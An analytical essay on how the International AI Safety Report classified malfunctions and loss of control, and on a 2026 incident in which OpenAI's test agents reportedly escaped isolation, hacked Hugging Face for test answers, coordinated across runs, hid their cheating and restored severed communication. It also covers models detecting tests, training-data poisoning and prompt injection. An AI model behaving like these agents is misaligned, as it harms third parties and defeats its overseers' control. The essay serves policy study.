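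Under that heading they described preliminary research in which some AI systems recognised that they were being tested and behaved differently as a result. This makes it harder to predict what a system will do in real use, and so may raise the risk that users or developers lose control of it. Most of the evidence came from theory and a small number of laboratory experiments. Other research had found that the relevant capabilities weren't yet good enough to cause harm in real use. Newer models write out reasoning steps before they answer. Overseers may be able to spot problems in those steps, but the steps don't always match how the model reached its answer.

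The Second Key Update, published in November 2025, covers safeguards. Bengio and colleagues write that technical safeguards aim to prevent misuse, for example by training models to refuse dangerous requests, and to prevent malfunctions or limit the damage they do. These aims match two of the three risk categories. The third, systemic risks, is absent, probably because technical safeguards such as chatbot filters can do little about problems like job losses.

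They also briefly mention human control. Researchers had spent part of the year on ways to maintain control over increasingly autonomous systems, but there was little evidence of how well these worked outside the laboratory. AI agents are hard to oversee because they act quickly and in complicated surroundings. Some developers had started requiring users to approve an agent's plan before it could act. Researchers had also proposed giving agents verifiable identities and logging what they do, so that investigators could trace which system had caused a problem and on whose authority.

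At least 12 companies had by then published or announced frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. These dealt mainly with weapons of mass destruction, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour. The companies therefore treated autonomous behaviour as a danger comparable to weapons, and apparently did not find it useful to group it with errors such as invented citations.

### From 13 risks to eight

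In his foreword to the 2026 report, Bengio writes that after extensive consultation the project narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", or risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. He doesn't say whom the project consulted or what they asked for. He says the scope was narrowed because careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and because a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the UN's scientific panel.

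Bengio and colleagues develop the first reason in their introduction. Governments that act before the evidence is clear may adopt useless or harmful measures, but waiting may leave people unprotected. A review of the science should help most where scientists know least, because this "evidence dilemma" is worst there.

They also cite the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which listed misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity among the risks of frontier AI, and recognised fairness, accountability, human rights and privacy as wider concerns. The 2026 report largely leaves those wider concerns to others. When planning the Bletchley summit, the British government had considered both bias and mass automation better suited to other forums. The 2026 report partly returns to that plan by dropping the section on bias, though it keeps the one on jobs.

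A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the topics that the 2025 report covered and the 2026 report doesn't. The 2026 report also drops the sections on the global AI R&D divide and market concentration, which the footnote doesn't mention. Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian government minister, writes in his foreword that the report reviews "concentration of power", but no section is about that.

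The table follows each section through the three editions.

| Category | Interim report, 2024 | 2025 report | 2026 report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Renamed in 2026 |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation | Renamed twice |
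| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks | Renamed in 2026 |
| Malicious use | Dual use science risks | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks | Renamed twice |
| Malfunctions | Product functionality issues | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges | Renamed twice |
| Malfunctions | Bias and underrepresentation | Bias | None | Renamed in 2025, removed in 2026 |
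| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control, active and passive | Loss of control, active only | Passive form partly moved in 2026 |
| Systemic risks | Labour market | Labour market | Labour market impacts | Renamed in 2026 |
| Systemic risks | None | None | Risks to human autonomy | Added in 2026 |
| Systemic risks | Global AI divide | Global AI R&D divide | None | Renamed in 2025, removed in 2026 |
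| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure | None | Removed in 2026 |
| Systemic risks | Environment | Environment | None | Removed in 2026 |
| Systemic risks | Privacy | Privacy | None | Removed in 2026 |
| Systemic risks | Copyright | Copyright | None | Removed in 2026 |
| Outside the three | Cross-cutting risk factors, in the risk chapter | General challenges, in the risk management chapter | Technical and institutional challenges, in the risk management chapter | Moved in 2025, renamed twice |
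| Outside the three | None | Open-weight models, in the risk chapter | Open-weight models, in the risk management chapter | Added in 2025, moved in 2026 |

The focus on the frontier doesn't fully explain this selection. The report still covers voice-clone fraud, although Bengio and colleagues note that many of the tools are free or cheap and require no technical skill. It also still covers invented facts, which ordinary chatbots produce every day. Yet it drops bias, even though a model that treats some groups unfairly may be one of the most capable in the world. Something else must have played a part, perhaps an expectation that the UN panel or someone else would cover the rest.

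Systemic risks fit the new focus on capabilities worst, because the glossary defines them as risks that don't arise directly from capabilities. Read literally, that definition means hardly any risk could be both emerging and systemic. The systemic category fell from six risks to two, one of them new, while malicious use kept all four of its sections.

Two of the dropped subjects, bias and privacy, came back as examples of unreliability. The 2026 report's table of reliability problems includes inaccurate and biased medical information, and an AI agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. Privacy leaks fit well there because they were always closer to malfunctions than to changes in society. Bias lost more coverage than privacy did, since the earlier editions explained how a hiring tool could come to undervalue older applicants and the 2026 report has no section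 on bias.

### Half of the malfunctions

With bias gone, loss of control is one of only two risks in the malfunctions category and takes up about eight of its 13 pages. Removing bias arguably made the category more coherent, since the MIT AI Risk Repository also puts bias in a different domain from unreliability and loss of control. But the contrast within the category is also greater now that it covers only unreliability, which most chatbot users have encountered, and loss of control, which some experts consider impossible.

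The section on reliability also has more in common with the one on loss of control, because much more of it now concerns AI agents. The 2025 report's table listed three types of bad output, and the 2026 table adds agents that use their tools wrongly and groups of agents that fail to coordinate. A person usually has the chance to notice a chatbot's mistake before acting on it, but an agent may have sent a message or changed a file before anyone notices the error.

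Groups of agents can make this worse. In a system that reviews research literature, for example, a lead agent might divide the work among several others, and an error by one could spread to the rest. Agents that share an underlying model might all make the same mistake. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of such failures in systems already in use, but they noted that the risk may grow as these systems become more common.

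Greater autonomy therefore makes both malfunctions more dangerous, because people have fewer chances to catch an agent's mistakes or its attempts to avoid being stopped. This is a better reason for discussing the two together than either earlier edition gave.

### What the writers now say about the categories

In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues write without qualification that the risks "fall into three categories". In the risk chapter, however, they call the categories "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive" and explain that one risk may cut across several. They add that including a risk doesn't mean it is likely or severe, or that governments need to act on it. These caveats partly address Dobbe's complaint that the 2025 report hadn't considered how complete its list was, but they don't explain why any particular risk is in its category.

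The chapter also introduces malfunctions differently. The 2025 report's summary began with users who don't intend to cause harm. The new definition leaves out the user and refers to AI systems that "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways". This better covers an agent that skilfully resists being switched off, because a system can meet the definition without failing at anything. The word "unexpected" fits such behaviour less well, since the report devotes eight pages to the possibility.

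Bengio and colleagues now distinguish loss of control from the unwanted behaviour of present-day systems. Nobody intends a chatbot to insult its user, but an engineer can correct it or take it offline. Loss of control would require far more capable systems that undermined oversight in sophisticated ways. This distinction weakens one argument for classing loss of control as a malfunction, that it is simply a severe form of a familiar fault. It doesn't defeat the argument, because Bengio and colleagues leave open whether today's misaligned behaviour foreshadows something worse.

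The 2026 report also defines loss of control in two slightly different ways. In the section on loss of control, regaining control must be impossible or extremely costly. In the executive summary and the glossary, there must be "no clear path to regaining control", which is close to the 2025 wording. Suppose an AI system had spread through a country's data centres and people could stop it only by shutting them all down for a month. The path to regaining control would be clear but extremely costly, so this would count as loss of control under the section's definition but not the glossary's. The section's definition seems preferable, since most people would call this a loss of control.

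The 2026 report describes two groups of experts on loss of control, down from three in both earlier editions. One group considers it implausible, and the other considers it likely enough to deserve attention because it could be so severe. Between the earlier editions, the middle group's estimate of the likelihood had gone from "low" to "modest". The 2026 report uses neither word, so readers can't tell whether that group's estimate changed again.

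The final change moves passive loss of control out of malfunctions and into the pages on human autonomy, which, according to a footnote, discuss "similar scenarios" in part. This removes the worst misfit in the 2025 scheme, which had counted a society that handed its decisions to well-functioning AI as an example of a malfunction. It is unclear how much of the subject the pages on human autonomy cover.

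### Three conditions for loss of control

In the 2025 report, active loss of control depended mainly on whether AI systems could undermine human control and whether they would. The 2026 report adds a third condition, which is that such systems are deployed where they have the opportunity to do damage.

The first condition is sufficient *capability*. The 2026 report lists seven relevant capabilities, down from ten, and describes the list as a selection. It still treats cyberattacks and the automation of AI research as relevant, though neither is on the new list. Experts disagree about which capabilities a system would need and how good it would have to be at each.

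At the time, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The length of the tasks they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But agents failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. Researchers had seen simple forms of deception and interference with oversight in laboratory experiments, where the systems usually failed in basic ways or got caught. No system could reliably carry out all the main steps needed to copy itself to new computers. To escape control, a system would have to combine several such abilities over a long period in the real world.

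These findings rest on evidence published before December 2025, and assessments of a capability that doubles every seven months soon become out of date. The tests were also becoming less reliable, because models now regularly identified them as tests. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed until the model was in use, so the lack of evidence for one should not be too reassuring.

The second condition is a *propensity* to use these capabilities against human control. Someone might give a system this propensity on purpose, out of malice or because they think people should have less control over AI. The report also suggests that people who become emotionally attached to AI systems may want to free them from restrictions for ethical reasons. Nobody knows how common such motives are, or whether people who have them could direct a future system against human control.

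The more common concern is that training produces the propensity by accident. There was some early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to discover unwanted behaviour that their training mistakenly rewards. The section drops the mathematical arguments about power-seeking, which both earlier editions had discussed and heavily qualified. This makes the case for the risk more empirical, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments can't yet show how today's behaviour would carry over to much more capable systems.

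The third condition is an enabling *deployment environment*. Here the writers rely on a November 2025 paper whose first author, Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, also belongs to the report's writing group. It names three features that matter:

- *Criticality* is the importance of whatever the AI system deals with, such as a power grid or a financial system.
- *Access* is the means it has of affecting the world, such as an internet connection or cloud computing.
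- *Permissions* are the actions it may take, such as running code or making payments.

For example, an agent that manages cloud computing could create new computing resources for itself, but a customer service chatbot couldn't. Competition may push companies to grant more access and permissions, because restrictions take time and money.

Only the second condition resembles a malfunction. Developers are trying to build agents that can carry out long plans, so a system that meets the first condition is working as intended in that respect. The third is a decision by the people who deploy the system. Dobbe had argued that safety depends on where and how people use AI as well as on the AI itself, and this part of the 2026 report is compatible with his view. The heading still directs attention to the machine, although a power company that could do little about a model's hidden goals could reduce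 the risk by refusing to let the model run the grid.

### Risks to human autonomy

Risks to human autonomy are the only new risk in the 2026 report. Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as a capacity for self-rule that requires values and motives that are really one's own (authenticity), the freedom and opportunity to act on them (agency), and the ability to understand, plan and exercise self-control (competence). AI might affect all three.

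Some of the evidence concerns competence. In an observational study of colonoscopies at several medical centres, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI three months after they started using it. Something else might have changed during those months, but the result is worrying because the clinicians were experienced professionals doing their usual work. In a study of 666 people, those who used AI tools more scored lower on a scale of critical thinking. This evidence is weaker because the participants assessed themselves, and people who dislike careful thinking may use AI more.

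Other studies concern automation bias, the tendency to accept automated suggestions without checking them properly. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system, some of which were wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra effort, and those with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. In another study, participants wrote with a chatbot that favoured certain opinions, and both their texts and their own views moved towards those opinions.

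The 2026 report also discusses emotional dependence. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and about 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania. The second figure is roughly 490,000 people, which implies about a million for the first. Neither figure shows that ChatGPT caused the problem. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health condition, although they may amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable.

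The evidence on AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional relationships, is just as mixed. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness and less contact with other people, others find that the chatbots reduce loneliness, and at least one randomised study found no measurable effect on social health or dependence. Most of the 404 regular users in one survey had everyday reasons for talking to them, mainly fun and curiosity.

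Nearly all of this is about individuals. A person could become dependent on a companion app even if nobody else used it, so dependence is a doubtful example of a risk from widespread deployment. It does fit the glossary's definition, under which a change in human behaviour is enough to make a risk systemic.

Passive loss of control concerns whole societies and gets only a few sentences near the end of the section. Some researchers argue that people with weaker decision-making skills would be worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, and that many small losses of autonomy could add up to affect society as a whole. Bengio and colleagues call these possibilities highly speculative and say nobody has good methods for measuring them.

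Even this covers only part of the passive form. A ministry could hand its decisions to AI because AI was cheaper and more accurate, while its officials remained as sharp and independent as before. They would keep their individual autonomy, but AI would control the decisions. The glossary defines "collective autonomy" as a group's capacity to form and act on shared goals, which is much closer to what such a society would lose, but the section doesn't use the term. The 2026 report therefore puts the passive form in a more suitable category but leaves out most of its content.

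### New writers and reviewers

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, joined the writing group for the 2026 report. The section on autonomy cites the paper for the point about decision-making skills and oversight. It leaves out the paper's main argument, that economies and states may stop serving people once they no longer need people's work. The list of contributors doesn't show who wrote which section, so readers can't tell whether either of them was involved in moving the passive form.

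Dobbe was one of about 70 informal reviewers. The pages on reliability cite a chapter he wrote in 2022 to support a general remark about monitoring AI systems. There is no public record of what he said about the draft or what the writers did with his comments. At least one of his objections to the 2025 report still applies, because the glossary's definition of an AI system leaves out the people who operate it.

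Allan Dafoe and Dan Hendrycks, who each helped to devise an earlier classification of AI risks, were also informal reviewers. Deborah Raji and Hendrycks's co-author Mantas Mazeika both helped to write the interim report, but neither was a writer of the 2026 report. The three headings stayed the same, although Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl had replaced Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who led the writing when the headings first appeared.

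### Cases that still cross the borders

The report puts its section on manipulation under malicious use, but the section includes harm that nobody intends. For example, a company may design a companion app to keep people talking for as long as possible, and some users may become dependent on it. The company doesn't mean to hurt them, so this isn't malicious use by the glossary's definition. It is also hard to call a malfunction, because the app works as its developer intended. The section on autonomy covers the same dependence as a systemic risk, which seems a better fit.

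Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence on manipulation is relevant to other risks. In one experiment, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after they talked to an AI system, compared with 9 points after they talked to another person. A fraudster could exploit that persuasive power, and a future AI system could use it to keep its overseers from shutting it down.

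Between them, the interim report and the 2026 report discuss flattery under all three headings. In its section on loss of control (malfunctions), the interim report used chatbots that tell users what they want to hear as an example of how AI systems game their objectives. The 2026 report discusses the same behaviour in its sections on manipulation (malicious use) and human autonomy (systemic risks).

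Attacks on AI systems moved the other way, from malicious use to malfunctions. The Second Key Update treats prompt injection as a form of misuse. According to developers' own figures, attackers who had ten attempts succeeded about half the time. Less than three months later, the 2026 report covered prompt injection mainly under reliability, though that section is mostly about unintended failures. One practical reason to cover it there is that training a model on difficult inputs can protect it against both attacks and ordinary mistakes.

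Attackers can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can be enough to make a model misbehave whenever it receives a particular prompt. An engineer investigating the failure might at first see only an unreliable product. The failure would be a malfunction or malicious use depending on how the documents got into the data, which the engineer might never find out.

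## Reception of the 2026 report and the AI agent incidents that followed

Most summaries of the 2026 report repeated its three headings but differed on what a malfunction is. Some included loss of control, while the only example in at least one government's summary was misleading information. Five months after the report came out, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems. The event resembled a risk the report had treated as hypothetical, and people had to decide what to call it.

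### What readers took a malfunction to be

The table compares six summaries from the Australian government, the sustainable development institute IISD, the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the German technology site heise online (*AI Safety Report 2026*), the security association ASIS International and the research group BISI. The sample is small and unsystematic, so it can show how much the readings differ but not how common each is.

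| Summary | Examples of malfunctions | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Australian government | Misleading information | No mention |
| IISD | Reliability challenges | "Possible" |
| Inside Privacy | Invented information, faulty code, misleading medical advice | A full paragraph, including the disagreement among experts |
| heise online | Faulty code, false output, misleading advice | One clause |
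| ASIS International | Invented information, faulty code, misleading medical advice | "Hypothesized" |
| BISI | Does not use the heading | Part of a passage on unreliable safety tests |

Loss of control takes up more than half of the report's pages on malfunctions, but the Australian government's page omits it, possibly because the page presents the three categories as evidence that AI systems "are creating real-world harms" and loss of control was not doing so in February 2026. The page's examples for the other two categories, cyberattacks and labour market risks, are both sections of the report, so readers may assume that its example for malfunctions, misleading information, is equally representative.

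IISD describes malfunctions as "due to reliability challenges and possible loss of control", as if losing control caused the malfunction. In the 2026 report, loss of control is a type of malfunction. heise online, in an English translation of a German article, reports that the risk of loss of control "still exists", which could suggest that existing systems already posed it. Inside Privacy is more careful and repeats the report's judgement that systems showed early signs of the relevant behaviour but were not yet very capable of it.

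BISI discussed loss of control alongside AI systems that recognise when they are being tested, rather than following the report's headings. Company policies and new regulations rely heavily on tests before release, and BISI warned that these tests might miss the capabilities a system would need to escape control. An official might find this warning more useful than the word "malfunction", which doesn't suggest that a good test result could be misleading.

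Some summaries also overstate government support for the report. BISI describes it as backed by over 30 countries. The CADE project writes in *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* that countries and international organisations nominated the more than 100 experts who guided it. These countries and organisations nominated only the advisory panel. Readers of these summaries could wrongly conclude that 30 governments had agreed to call loss of control a malfunction.

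### Little protest over the dropped subjects

The 2026 report's narrower scope seems to have drawn little public criticism. The Australian government, IISD, Inside Privacy, heise online and BISI all describe the report without mentioning that it dropped its sections on bias, privacy and the environment.

Critics of the narrower scope could use two of BISI's points. BISI notes that many deepfake tools run on older, widely available models, which rules for frontier AI don't cover. The same could be true of a biased hiring tool, so a focus on frontier AI may miss harm from ordinary products. BISI also describes the priorities of the India AI Impact Summit, for which Bengio's team timed the report. The summit's three pillars were "People, Planet, and Progress", and India emphasised fair access to computing power and data. But the report had just dropped its sections on the environment and on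 the unequal distribution of AI research.

Bengio and colleagues had already given their reasons: careful analysis helps most where uncertainty is high, and others, including the UN's scientific panel, would cover more ground. The first reason works fairly well for bias, which researchers had studied for years, but less well for the environment. The UN panel listed AI's environmental effects among the areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions, partly because nobody measures them in a standard way.

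The second reason has held up better. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covered many of the dropped subjects in its preliminary report of July 2026. It found that current models discriminate against many people and cultures, and that mass data collection seriously challenges the right to privacy. It also discussed AI's use of energy, water and minerals, and estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. In one example of unequal performance across languages, machine translation into Tigrinya turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel grouped its findings by subject, such as human rights or the economy, and did not make loss of control a separate domain. It wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and repeated this under "Management,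 governance and reliability". The panel thus also placed control near reliability, but treated it as a gap in knowledge rather than a product fault.

### AI agents outside their test environments

The most widely discussed incident of 2026 began with tests of how well OpenAI's models could hack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the test answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities and had given them no direct internet access.

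The UN panel examined the case in a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. According to the panel, between May and July agents got past network restrictions, communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and tried to hide their cheating. No human directed the individual steps. In a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores, because most of the agents already had answers that the test would have accepted.

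Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), also lists models from Meta as involved, but the monitor's text is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official views, so it is weak evidence.

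The OpenAI case is the better test of the report's risk categories because more people have examined it. OpenAI and Hugging Face have published accounts, as have METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that investigated the models' behaviour.

### Three ways to sort the same incident

The incident gets a different answer depending on whether one asks what people intended, what harm resulted or whether they regained control.

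| Question | Answer | Where the 2026 report covers such cases |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone intend harm? | No | Malfunctions |
| What harm resulted? | A cyberattack on another company | Malicious use |
| Did people regain control? | Yes | Malfunctions, but not as loss of control |

OpenAI's staff had asked the models to hack, but only within a test, and did not want them to attack Hugging Face. The incident therefore fits the definition of a malfunction rather than malicious use, though people may disagree about how unexpected the behaviour was. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* points out that AI systems had been finding strange ways to cheat on tests for years and had recently become excellent hackers. Nobody predicted this particular attack, but someone who knew both facts could have expected something like it.

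Sorting by harm leads instead to the report's section on cyberattacks, which comes under malicious use. Much of it would matter to a company in Hugging Face's position, because a defender has to find the intruder, shut it out and replace stolen passwords whether a criminal or a misaligned agent is responsible.

Hugging Face also couldn't have classified the incident by intent at first. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect its own agents to it until 20 July. Before then, a criminal directing an AI agent would have been a reasonable explanation. Classifying attacks by intent is therefore more useful for explaining them afterwards than for deciding what to do while they are happening.

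People regained control of the agents, but it took more than one attempt. OpenAI wrote that one of its teams had noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May. Staff who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant it was. Their repairs cut off the agents' communication, but the agents had restored it by 8 July. Hugging Face then stopped the activity on its own systems, and on 19 July OpenAI began shutting down the test runs. OpenAI also deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it.

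This was not loss of control as the 2026 report defines it, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. The UN panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system, without requiring that the situation be permanent or costly to reverse. Under that definition, one could argue that OpenAI temporarily lost control of its agents, because it wasn't reliably constraining them for several days in July. The panel describes the incident more cautiously, as a warning of one possible route to loss of control.

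The incident therefore fits the malfunctions category but neither of its two sections. It wasn't loss of control, and "reliability challenges" is a poor description of agents that carried out a long and difficult attack. The 2026 report discusses misaligned behaviour that falls short of loss of control, but mainly as evidence about a future risk, so it has no obvious place for a system that causes real damage through misalignment and is then stopped by people.

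The report gives three conditions for loss of control: capability, propensity and environment. In the press release, Bengio says that all three "came together in a real system, not a laboratory" during the incident, yet people still stopped the agents. For loss of control, each condition would therefore have to be strong enough for the system to withstand attempts to stop it, not just present to some degree.

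The third condition now also looks less independent of the first. The 2026 report describes the environment largely in terms of the access and permissions people give a system. OpenAI had not given its agents open access to the internet, but they were capable enough to obtain it. A power company could still reduce the risk by refusing to connect an agent to the grid, but it would have to consider what access the agent could gain by itself.

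### Competing labels

In the report's terms, OpenAI first classified the incident by its harm, then by its cause as it learned more. Its July announcement was labelled "Security" and called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". By late August, OpenAI was describing the agents' actions as misaligned and the incident as a "warning shot". On a later page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it explained that it had first understood the incident mainly as a security issue but now considered cybersecurity incidents to be one way in which misalignment can cause harm.

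Journalists often used more dramatic language. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) uses "rogue" in its headline, but quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the event "a significant security incident". *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) describes an "agent containment problem", which places the failure in the barriers around the agents as much as in the agents themselves.

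Hiscott and colleagues also used the phrase "rogue AI agents". One of them, Dan Hendrycks, had helped propose a separate category for rogue AIs in 2023. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) rejects the word because it compares AI to people in an unhelpful way and hides many important issues. Astral Codex Ten argues that calling the incident anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point. It accepts that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and may have set up the test badly, but doesn't think this changes what the AI did.

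The sharpest disagreement is over whether to describe the incident as a failure of the AI or of the company. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the UN panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a problem with the model. They fear that this makes misconduct look like a technical mystery and distracts from corporate liability, a well-tested way to deal with harmful companies. They are criticising the panel's brief, but their argument applies equally to the word "malfunction". It resembles Dobbe's complaint that the 2025 report looked for the causes of harm in the software and neglected the organisations around it.

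The panel said in its press release that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. OpenAI acted on both explanations. It tightened the isolation of its test environments and restricted internet access, and it put more effort into alignment training and into monitoring the models' written reasoning. Better isolation could have prevented this attack, but it would not have changed what the models were disposed to do once they got out.

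According to the OECD monitor, Alabama opened an official investigation, and Hiscott and colleagues reported that members of Congress had demanded urgent action to understand the attack and prevent others. An earlier entry in the monitor, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), attributed the attack to the AI system's "malfunction", the International AI Safety Report's own term, and in the next sentence called the escape a failure in control and containment. An AI system wrote the entry, so it shows only that the two labels are easy to combine.

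Bengio mostly spoke about control. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he called the recent incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". This is compatible with his report's definition, since a preview need not be an actual loss of control. He went further in an interview with the news agency AFP, which the Korea Times published as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). At the UN Security Council, he said the agents' actions "would be crimes if committed by a human", which helps explain why they seem to belong under malicious use even though no human intended the attack.

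### Did AI systems still lack the capabilities?

The 2026 report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, based on evidence from before December 2025. At least one related finding was soon out of date. As Inside Privacy noted, the report had found that AI systems were not yet carrying out cyberattacks fully autonomously, but by July OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company without anyone directing the steps. OpenAI concluded that capabilities that had been theoretical applied in real-world settings.

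AI agents may also have been improving faster than the report estimated. The report estimated that the length of programming tasks agents could complete was doubling about every seven months, while the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave a range of four to seven months. Doubling every four months would increase that length eightfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold if it doubled every seven months.

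The broader judgement is harder to reject. The agents could hack and coordinate, but loss of control would require them to keep going after people had noticed and tried to stop them. People noticed them within days of the main attack, and the agents sometimes interfered with each other's work. However, they combined several relevant capabilities outside a laboratory, which the report had described as a major remaining obstacle.

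OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the test, and the agents got past the isolation that remained. In August, OpenAI concluded that, without sufficient safeguards, its models could find and exploit security weaknesses across several computer systems. The incident is consistent with the 2026 report's judgement that AI systems still lacked some of the capabilities needed for loss of control. That judgement isn't very reassuring, because companies are working hard to make their systems more capable.

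People regained control partly because OpenAI held the prototype and could deactivate it. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If thousands of people had already downloaded such a model, its developer could not switch off every copy. The same behaviour could then be much harder to stop, even if the model were no more capable.

None of these assessments gives a probability for loss of control. The UN panel declined to estimate its likelihood or timing, and pointed out that stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to stop more capable ones.

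### Plans for the next edition

Bengio had singled out AI agents as an important emerging risk before the incidents became public. At a February 2026 panel on the report, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), he described agents that run for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with each other, with less human oversight. He also promised to keep supporting independent scientific assessments of AI.

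By early December 2026, the project did not appear to have published another Key Update or announced plans for a third full edition. It is therefore unclear whether the project will keep the three risk categories, or where it would place an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

The UN panel's plans are clearer. According to its *Preliminary Report* page, its next annual report will inform a global meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027. The panel also plans to publish more briefs on urgent subjects, possibly including the environment and child safety. Its brief on OpenAI's agents already covers much of what a Key Update might have covered, but it uses a broader definition of loss of control and has no "malfunctions" heading.
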